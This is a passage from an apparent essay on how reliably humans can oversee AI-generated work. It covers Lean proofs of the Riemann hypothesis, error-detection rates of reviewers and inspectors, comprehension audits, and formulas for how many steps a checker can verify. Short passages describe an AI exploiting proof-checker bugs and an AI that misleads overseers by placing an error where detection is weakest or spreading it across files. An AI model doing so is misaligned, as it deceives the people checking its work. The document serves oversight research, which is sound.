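The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs, and one that let it accept an invalid proof would undermine everything else. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few such bugs before 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. AI systems were also writing more of the proofs, so some people wondered whether one might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an AI system attempt this unasked. The Lean Language Reference nevertheless puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category and recommends stricter checks for them.

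One defence against kernel bugs is to run several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Human reviewers are harder to make independent, because two referees who both trust a famous author may skip the same step.

Another defence is to prove that a kernel works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote under Breitner's close supervision. It comes with a proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, and a fault in the software that runs con-leche could still cause a wrong answer. Breitner made a second version in another programming language so that a false theorem would have to get past two quite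 different sets of software.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take 42,500 hours, or more than 20 working years. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out how, using four questions that Buzzard had posted earlier that month.

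| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it as part of Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

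Only the first question required anyone to read mathematics. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at some input other than 1 and the negative even numbers, that input has real part ½. The release also includes a proof of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. Artificial Wasteland counts 19 lines in the statements of all the release's theorems, or 24 with the list of axioms. They can be this short because Mathlib already contains the definitions. But the statements about the wider family were new, so a reader could not rely on others having already checked them.

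Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why the new statements have the intended meaning and records the results of a separate check. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and the kernel accepted every file. A second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the results depend on and found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the copy of Mathlib used in the check with the official one, byte for byte. This rules out the trick of changing the definition of the zeta function while leaving the theorem's wording alone.

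Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Anthropic's own software, Claude Code. Other people ran checks of their own, and Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the work. The use of Anthropic's software would be worrying if Rubinstein's and Sutherland's checks were the only ones.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all of them accepted it. A person could read 76,000 lines in about five weeks at the speed programmers recommend, though probably without following much. Sernau also released an edition that is easier to read but about four times as long, at about 300,000 lines.

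### Knowing that a theorem holds and understanding why

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but no one had to understand the whole proof to establish this. In late November, Rubinstein was writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AI systems. The second draft had 265 pages and derived the hypothesis from thirteen simpler claims, none of which it fully proved. A reader could see how the theorem would follow from these claims but had to rely on the Lean code for their proofs.

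On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician's 940-page proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared, written by a person for people to read. It was less reliable than Alpöge's proof. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

An overseer who needs to know only whether a claim is true can rely on a formal proof, as long as she understands the statement it proves. Understanding the argument matters when she wants to know whether the same method would work elsewhere, or what would happen if an assumption changed. Most of the claims she has to judge are also too vague to state in Lean. For example, nobody has a formal definition of a fair loan decision. Formal proofs about neural networks also need a precise claim to start from, as do interactive proofs, in which a checker examines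 only part of an argument.

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to ask authors for evidence that they understand their work, as well as a correct paper. The programme committee of STOC, one of the field's main conferences, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI tools let people produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the area. For the 2027 conference, authors may use AI, but they must disclose substantive use and put their names on their submissions, which are public. Nobody may submit more than five papers. The call for papers also requires a 20- to 30-minute video for each paper, in which an author explains the work and what is new about it.

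Explaining something aloud should expose some gaps in understanding, as it did for people who thought they understood locks and zips. But an author can rehearse a talk or have an AI system write the script, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. The videos also take time to watch. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice the number in each of the previous two years. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members, not counting time spent checking proofs.

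## How much do expert reviewers and auditors catch?

Medical journals have planted errors in papers to measure what share their reviewers find, and other researchers have done the same with spreadsheets and mammograms. Nobody knows the share for mathematical referees. Financial audits and safety reviews are closer to what an overseer does, since someone has to sign at the end, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

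### Journal papers with planted errors

In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had accepted, added eight weaknesses and collected reports from 221 reviewers. In the same year William Baxt and colleagues obtained about 200 reviews of a fictitious trial of a migraine drug, which contained ten major errors. For a larger study, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues recruited 607 BMJ reviewers and sent them three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. The table leaves out the minor errors.

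| Experiment | Errors planted | Average found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Baxt | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| The same, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| The same, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Lack of time doesn't explain these results. The BMJ reviewers had three weeks for each paper, and *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that they spent an average of just under two hours on a review. The errors weren't all obscure, either. About two thirds of Baxt's reviewers didn't notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

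These figures may understate what reviewers could find if they had to list every error, because a reviewer who has found three fatal errors has little reason to look for a fourth. In the BMJ experiment, 76 per cent of untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found only about a quarter of its major errors. But an explanation given to an overseer may contain only one serious error, and a reviewer who finds a quarter of such errors will usually miss it.

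In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested whether training helps reviewers find errors. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, others received a self-teaching package, and a control group received neither. On the second paper, the workshop group found an average of 2.96 of the nine major errors, the self-taught group 3.14, and the control group 2.13. On the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups' lead was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

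The self-taught reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper, and 92 per cent did so. Every paper in the experiment was badly flawed, so we can't tell whether they would also have rejected more of the papers that were sound. They did name more of the real errors, so the training did more than make them suspicious. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) found no improvement even when new reviewers discussed their first three reviews with an experienced colleague.

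Neither hiding the authors' names from Godlee's reviewers nor making them sign their reports helped them find more weaknesses. Real papers seem no easier to check than doctored ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

### Spreadsheets, alone and in groups

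Spreadsheets resemble explanations in which each step depends on earlier ones. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Panko took steps to stop them from rushing. Individuals found 63 per cent of the errors and groups found 83 per cent.

When the groups met, they only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group left one out. An organisation could therefore get the same detection rate by having three people work separately and merging their lists.

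If the three students' chances of finding each error had been independent, groups would have found 95 per cent of the errors, since 1 − 0.37³ is 0.95. They found fewer because some errors were hard for everyone, so adding more checkers of the same kind would mostly find the easy errors again. For example, if each student had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of four easy errors and a 31 per cent chance of finding each of four hard ones, individuals would find 63 per cent on average and groups about 84 per cent.

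Merging lists also adds false alarms. Suppose each student wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct cells. If the three made these mistakes independently, their merged list would contain 27 per cent of the correct cells. By the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, a flag from one student would multiply the odds of an error by 6.3, while a flag on the merged list would multiply them by only 3.1. A cell that nobody flagged would be less likely to contain an error than a cell that one student had passed, but someone would have to check many more correct cells.

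Other experiments give similar results. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that participants found an average of 60 per cent of errors across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Some errors were much harder to find than others. In one of these studies, experienced developers looked for 14 errors, and none found them all. Fewer than 60 per cent of the developers caught even the simplest, and fewer than 10 per cent caught each of the three hardest.

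In a 1993 experiment by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, people inspecting spreadsheets found 56 per cent of the errors on average. Those with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but didn't find more errors. Panko also warns that inspectors rarely notice omissions. Someone who misunderstands the task may leave something out of a spreadsheet, and an inspector with the same misunderstanding won't notice that it's missing. Readers of AI reasoning traces tend to overlook omissions too.

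These rates are two or three times those of journal reviewers, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. Spreadsheet inspectors can test most cells against a clear standard, while journal reviewers have to judge whether a method was good enough and aren't asked to list every fault.

### When errors are rare

The papers and spreadsheets in these experiments were full of errors, but an overseer of a reliable AI system will see mostly sound work. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

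Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as airport staff look for weapons on an X-ray screen. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

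In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours.

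| Setting | Share of cases with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | about 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. Besides the difference in prevalence, the laboratory readers knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient's treatment depended on their readings. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

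The lower false-alarm rate in the clinic could be due to chance, but it fits the usual pattern. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. This is often sensible, but it makes an approval less informative. On these figures, a clean result reduces the odds of cancer by a factor of about six in the laboratory, but less than three in the clinic.

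The effect can be even stronger when particular targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. This matters if an AI system makes many kinds of mistake, because errors might be fairly common overall while the most dangerous kind is very rare.

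Most of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before answering did not remove the effect, and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at did not reduce it. Filming people improved their detection overall, but the gap in detection between rare and common targets remained. Experiments with two searchers have given conflicting results.

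Adding extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in a tenth of the displays. They mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and told the students where the T was after each answer. The students then found more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. False alarms increased in an earlier experiment that used bursts of common targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Many countries already require airport security systems to add fake weapons to the images of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

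The extra targets mainly helped people find targets that looked like them. When people had to search for both a T and an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the extras. An organisation could plant known errors in the explanations it sends to overseers, as a software company could in pull requests, but this might do little to help reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

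Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame lapses of attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some experiments people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly. An overseer who has to write down a reason for each approval would be less prone to that habit, but her mind could still wander.

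All of these experiments involved looking for things in pictures, so they don't prove that people who check arguments suffer from the same effect. They probably do, since people checking arguments can also get bored and expect to find nothing. An overseer would be unlikely to notice the problem from her own record, because if one explanation in a hundred is flawed, someone who approves everything without reading it will be right 99 per cent of the time.

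### The safety case for the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, and some AI researchers want to base them on interpretability findings about a network.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's project team less than two years earlier, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment that contained a very hot pipe. The safety case had rated a fire there as "improbable".

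Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review of the Nimrod aircraft, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. More than 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked "open" when BAE Systems handed over its work. According to the review, QinetiQ supported the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports or otherwise checking the work. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

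That assumption resembles the expectations of someone searching for a rare target, but the failure here went beyond careless searching. An adviser didn't read the safety case, so making it clearer or shorter would not have helped. The review can't show how often such failures happen, because it investigated a single aircraft after a disaster. Experiments could measure this by planting flaws in safety cases and counting how many of them reviewers find, but few have been done, and there seems to be no established detection rate.

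### What inspections of audits measure

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated, usually after examining a sample of transactions. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regularly inspects some of these audits. It found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024.

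These figures measure how often inspectors found deficiencies in auditors' work, not the share of errors that auditors missed. If an auditor accepts a company's figure for the goods in its warehouse without counting any, an inspector would record a deficiency even if the figure is right. Another auditor might count the boxes carefully but not realize that some are empty. She has missed an error, but an inspector may find nothing wrong with her work.

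The deficiency rate is also a share of audits, not of errors, and nobody knows how many errors the accounts contained. The inspectors choose many of the audits because they look risky, so the rate doesn't describe audits in general. The inspectors presumably overlook some deficiencies too.

In about two fifths of the inspected audits, a professional had signed an opinion without doing enough work to know whether it was right. An organisation could inspect its overseers' approvals in the same way, even where it cannot find out which explanations were wrong.

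Panko (2007) points out in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that auditors who check only a sample of a spreadsheet tend to concentrate on the riskiest parts, such as complicated formulas. But a spreadsheet may contain dozens of ordinary formulas for each complicated one, so most of its errors may be in the ordinary ones.

### Auditing people instead of documents

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different kind of audit, called a comprehension audit, for companies that use AI to do AI research. Independent auditors would test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. If those people don't, the company would have to pause that work, and any release that depends on it, until they do.

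The auditors pick a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. They may choose it at random or because of a warning sign, such as a team producing more code while its reviewers comment less. They study the code and records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. The team can use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer for them. They must disclose anything they learned only after they had approved the work.

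Each important aspect needs someone on the team who can answer questions about it, but no one has to know everything. The depth of knowledge required varies.

| Understanding required | Aspects of the work |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, how the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Key findings, analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model, root causes of its behaviour |

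The last row is a response to the objection that nobody fully understands modern AI systems. Staff have to understand what they built and did, but they don't have to explain the resulting model any better than the rest of the field can. So the audit leaves out some of the explanations that would be hardest for overseers to check.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After repeated failures, a whole unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board. Bodkin and colleagues want no individual to suffer for a bad result, since people who fear punishment will hide what they don't know.

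They give an invented example of a program that tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader describes the design well and says that the program excludes any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where the code does this, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat finished ones on tests it never completed. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request. A fixed list of questions might also have missed the problem, since the first answers were good.

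In a second invented example, an engineer leaves out a strange test result and can't justify the omission. The team still passes the audit because the engineer understands what happened and recognises the weakness when the auditor points it out. The audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether the work is right. Someone who understands a program can still overlook a defect in it, as the students who inspected spreadsheets did.

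Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. This assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it only 60 per cent of the time, they would need 29 audits for the same chance. A single failure is also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because 17 audits would have a 58 per cent chance of catching at least one even if only 5 per cent of contributions would fail.

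Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, and offer their findings as evidence that understanding is declining. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output grew by 183 per cent. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 54 per cent fewer comments per line than in early 2024 on code with no detectable AI involvement, and 64 per cent fewer on code with traces of it. People continued to review about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but for accounts that submit pull requests in very large numbers, the share fell from about half to below 30 per cent.

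These figures suggest that reviewers' attention is stretched, as it was at the software company where pull requests tripled, but they don't directly show a loss of understanding. If people submit nearly three times as much code and comments per line fall by a little more than half, reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before. Many AI tools leave no trace, so some of the code in the first group probably came from AI, which could explain why comments on it fell almost as much.

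Another objection is that an auditor who depends on a company for income or access may hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues' best answer is that the company should not choose its auditor, which would probably require a law. Teams might also cram before the audit meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, but an auditor may still struggle to tell whether someone understood the work when she approved it or learned it the night before. A further objection is that human understanding is unnecessary because AI could check the work instead. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate on its own.

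No company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time. One of their criteria for success is that two auditors, grading separately, agree at least 90 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit had missed the gaps. The organisers could distinguish these possibilities by borrowing the method of the journal experiments. They would include in the meetings some volunteers who had not done the work and had only a day to study it, and count how many of them the auditors passed.

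## How large an explanation can people check reliably?

If one step in a hundred is wrong and a checker notices 60 per cent of errors, she can check about 12 steps before the chance of missing an error passes 5 per cent. This figure comes from a simple formula and depends heavily on how common errors are and what share of them she notices. It applies only to steps she can judge one at a time.

### Too much at once, or too many steps

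People can't reliably check a step that involves more variables than they can consider together. *How many variables can humans process?* reports that trained people could only guess at five-way interactions. One such step can keep a person from checking an explanation, even if the rest of it fits on a page.

An explanation can also have too many steps to check reliably. The best evidence comes from people looking for planted errors in reasoning traces, code, spreadsheets and journal papers. Each error was usually confined to one place, so a reader could in principle recognise it on reaching that place.

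Taking notes makes each step of checking easier but adds steps, and each step is another chance to overlook a mistake. Delocalised defects involve both problems, the difficulty of each step and the number of steps.

### The chance that an error survives

Suppose an explanation has n steps. Each step is wrong with probability p, and the checker notices a wrong step with probability d, the detection rate. The chance that a given step is wrong and she misses it is p(1 − d). If the steps are independent, so that an error or a miss at one of them makes no difference to the others, the chance that at least one error survives is

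> 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If an explanation has 100 steps, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 63 per cent chance that it contains at least one error. If a checker catches 60 per cent of errors, the chance that any remain falls to 33 per cent. If the checker catches 90 per cent, it falls to 9.5 per cent. People inspecting spreadsheets catch about 60 per cent of errors on average, which is slightly better than developers managed when told to look for security flaws.

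It makes almost no difference whether the overseer corrects the errors she finds or rejects any explanation in which she finds one. At d = 0.6, about 33 per cent of the hundred-step explanations in which she finds no errors still contain at least one.

The next table gives the largest number of steps for which the chance of a surviving error is at most 5 per cent.

| Chance that a step is wrong | Nobody checks | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 |
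|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1% | 5 | 12 | 51 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 128 | 512 |

The average number of errors left after checking is n × p × (1 − d), and the 5 per cent threshold allows about one for every 20 explanations. Making errors ten times rarer therefore has the same effect as cutting the share that checkers miss to a tenth. The threshold is arbitrary. With p at 1 per cent and d at 0.6, a threshold of 1 per cent would allow two steps, and one of 20 per cent would allow 55.

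People get roughly 1 to 5 per cent of program statements and spreadsheet formulas wrong when they first write them, so 1 per cent is a fairly optimistic figure for human work. There is no comparable general figure for AI systems. An organisation would have to estimate the error rate, p, for its own system and task, for example by checking a small sample of explanations in full.

### Adding reviewers

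Three reviewers who each find 60 per cent of errors will together miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, if their misses are independent. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the three could check 80 steps with no more than a 5 per cent chance of missing an error, while one reviewer could check only 12.

Suppose that 30 per cent of errors are invisible to all three reviewers, and that each reviewer finds 86 per cent of the rest. Each still finds 60 per cent overall, but together they miss about 30 per cent, nearly all of them the invisible ones. They could check only 16 steps, and no number of similar reviewers could check more than 17.

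The 30 per cent is an assumption, but reviewers do share blind spots. In Panko's spreadsheet experiment, students looked for errors alone and in groups of three. Their results would fit a shared blind spot covering about 16 per cent of the errors, if all the other errors were equally easy to find.

AI reviewers also miss some of the same flaws as each other. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 265 real code changes that had each introduced a security flaw. A model got credit only if it explained what caused the flaw. The best found 78.1 per cent of the flaws and the worst 32.5 per cent. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eight missing a particular flaw would have been about one in 5,400, so together they should almost certainly have found all 265, but all eight missed the same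 23.

One of the eight models, running in software that Anthropic designed for security reviews, looked for 22 of those 23 flaws and found six. But each successful report listed more than a dozen possible problems, so a person would still have had to work out which one mattered. A second reviewer who works differently may be more useful than several who work the same way.

Reviewers should also work separately. In *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 experienced professionals tested a small program using seven methods. In the most effective methods, judged by errors found and cost, two people tested the program independently and then pooled their findings.

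Engineers who study human error in nuclear plants have a standard way to model linked failures. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, dates from 1983 and raises the chance that someone will fail at a task if the previous task went wrong. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reduce its equations to one formula:

> chance of a second failure after a first = a + (1 − a)k

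Here k is the chance of failing at the second task if the two tasks were unrelated, and a is the degree of dependence between them, which THERP sets at 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 per cent. If we apply this to two reviewers who each miss 40 per cent of errors, and set a at 50 per cent, the second reviewer misses 70 per cent of the errors the first missed. Together they miss 28 per cent of all errors, compared with 16 per cent if they were independent.

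The formula is more useful than THERP's values for a, which had no documented basis even though engineers have used them for over 40 years. Yang and Park estimated new values from students operating a simulated plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, but each was based on at most two joint failures. The link between one operator's successive actions may also be stronger or weaker than the link between two reviewers' judgements.

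Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, starts with what connects two errors and whether the connection makes them independent, completely dependent or something in between. An organisation could ask the same about its reviewers before counting them as separate checks. Two people who have just read the same AI-written summary probably aren't independent.

### A day of reading

People can read far more in a day than they can check reliably. At 400 lines an hour, a pace often recommended for code review, someone can read 2,400 lines in six hours. If one line in a thousand is wrong, those lines would contain 2.4 errors on average, and a reader who catches 60 per cent of errors would have a 62 per cent chance of missing at least one. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the reader would have to stop after 128 lines, or about 19 minutes.

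The chance falls to 14 per cent if three independent readers each spend the day on the same 2,400 lines, but only to 52 per cent with the 30 per cent blind spot. An organisation that plans its reviews by how much people can read in the time available will therefore assign far more than they can check to this standard.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose that 10 per cent of explanations are flawed, and that an overseer rejects 60 per cent of the flawed ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. By the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, 4.7 per cent of the explanations she accepts are flawed. Her approval divides the odds of a flaw by 2.25.

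Anyone who relies on the overseer's approval needs to know what share of the explanations were flawed before she checked them. If half were flawed, 31 per cent of those she accepted would be flawed. If 10 per cent were flawed, then to reduce the share among accepted explanations to 1 per cent, she would have to reject 92 per cent of the flawed ones without rejecting more sound ones than she does now.

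In factory inspection, a higher detection rate can come with many false alarms. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports a test of 82 inspectors on parts used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, slightly more than the industry average of 80 per cent, but they also rejected 35 per cent of the good ones. If a tenth of the parts were defective, only 2.5 per cent of the accepted parts would be defective, but 79 per cent of the rejected parts would be good.

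False alarms also accumulate as an explanation grows. With the plainest format that Lim and colleagues tested, people wrongly flagged 7.7 per cent of sound traces, or about 2 per cent per step. If that rate held for longer traces, which nobody has tested, people would wrongly flag some step in nearly nine out of ten sound traces of 100 steps. An overseer then couldn't reject every trace she doubted. She would have to investigate each doubt, which takes time, or raise fewer doubts and miss more errors.

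### An error placed on purpose

The survival formula assumes that errors are accidental. The accidental error rate, p, no longer matters when someone wants a false explanation accepted, because they need only one error and can choose where to put it. An AI system that misleads its overseer could do the same.

Suppose a checker notices 63 per cent of errors at 95 of the 100 steps but only 3 per cent at the other five. She catches 60 per cent on average, yet she misses an error at one of those five steps 97 per cent of the time. Three such checkers would all miss it 91 per cent of the time, even if they worked independently. A rate as low as 3 per cent is realistic, since only 3 per cent of Braz and colleagues' uninstructed reviewers noticed the logged password.

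An attacker can also choose the kind of error. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 81 per cent of developers found a well-known flaw that lets users slip commands into a database query. Only 40 per cent found another failure to check users' input, which was also simple but harder to recognise. An attacker who chose the second flaw instead of the first would raise the chance of getting past a reviewer from 19 to 60 per cent.

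An error may be harder to find when it is spread across several places than when it sits in one long text. The AI models that Yang and colleagues tested found about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in a single file, but fewer than four in ten of those whose cause was spread over five or more. This pattern held among changes of similar size, and size itself had little or no association with detection. If people behave similarly, a short explanation that refers to many other documents could hide an error better than a long one that stands alone.

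### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but a single misunderstanding can make several steps wrong. Suppose that the 100 steps form 20 groups of five, and that each group has a 1 per cent chance of being entirely wrong. The average number of wrong steps stays the same, but the chance that at least one step is wrong falls from 63 to 18 per cent. If the checker notices 60 per cent of the bad groups, the chance that one survives is about 8 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for independent errors. So the formula can overestimate the chance that an error survives, although an explanation with a bad group has at least five wrong steps.

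An estimate that treats each step separately is too optimistic if the error lies in the relation between two steps. A hundred steps make 4,950 pairs. Nobody has measured how often distant parts of an explanation conflict, so the rates here are invented. Suppose that one pair in 10,000 conflicts, and that the checker notices 30 per cent of conflicts. The chance that at least one conflict goes unnoticed is then 29 per cent. With 200 steps, there are 19,900 pairs and the chance rises to 75 per cent. Whatever the true rates are, the number of pairs roughly quadruples when the length doubles.

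The detection rate may also fall as people read on. If it fell steadily from 61 per cent at the first step to 36 per cent at the last (the rates for the discount error in the first and last files), the chance that 100 steps would still contain an error after checking would be 40 per cent. Differences between people matter less to an organisation's average. If half of its overseers found 90 per cent of errors and half found 30 per cent, about 30 per cent of their hundred-step explanations would still contain an error after checking. But the share would be 9.5 per cent for the first group and just over 50 per cent for the second.

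Extra time raises the detection rate only up to a point. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues) reports that complex inspection tasks typically have error rates of 20 to 30 per cent. It also describes a two-stage model of inspection, in which the inspector has to look at the flaw and then judge that it is one. The model fitted both detections and false alarms well in 11 data sets, with one exception.

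A checker who properly examines 80 per cent of the steps, and recognises 75 per cent of the errors in those steps, has a detection rate of 60 per cent. If a second reading gives her another 80 per cent chance of examining each step, she will have examined 96 per cent of them and found 72 per cent of all errors. However long she spends checking, she can't find more than 75 per cent, and at that rate 22 per cent of hundred-step explanations would still contain an error.

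This would explain why extra time helped developers to find the logged password but made no clear difference for MD5. The AI reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study also failed mostly at the second stage. In 68 per cent of their misses, they reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but blamed something else. (They had little trouble finding the right file, because the proposed change nearly always included it.)

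The formula also treats p and d as independent, but people find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that as p fell from 1 to 0.1 per cent, a checker's miss rate rose from 12 to 30 per cent, the two rates that Evans and colleagues measured in radiologists. She could then check 170 steps, up from 42. If her miss rate had stayed at 12 per cent, she could have checked 427.

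She might recover some of this loss by flagging more readily, but she would also raise more false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching pictures. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change.

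The bias towards "absent" was stronger in experiments that told people after each answer whether they were right. Overseers seldom find out so quickly, so the bias may affect them less. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a sign that the published average may be too high.

### Estimates for different kinds of material

The table below applies the formula to the main experiments with planted errors. The last column extrapolates from the measured detection rates to show how many steps one person could check before the chance of missing an error passed 5 per cent, if one step in a hundred were wrong. A step is a statement, formula or line of code that the checker can judge separately.

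| Material | Size tested | Share of errors one person found (measured) | Steps one person could check (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reasoning traces with a wrong figure or premise | About 4 steps | 52–96%, depending on format | 10–113 |
| AI moral reasoning with contradictions, inventions or omissions | One short trace | 39–69%, lowest for omissions | 8–16 |
| Code with security flaws, no special instructions | 160 lines | 3–21% | 5–6 |
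| The same code, with instructions to look for security flaws | 160 lines | 46–62% | 9–13 |
| Code with ordinary defects | Five files of 44–63 lines | 36–61% | 7–13 |
| Spreadsheets | One spreadsheet | 56–63% | 11–13 |
| Medical research papers | One paper | 25–34% | 6–7 |
| AI reasoning traces of 100 steps or more | None | Not measured | Unknown |
| Research-level mathematical proofs | None | Not measured | Unknown |

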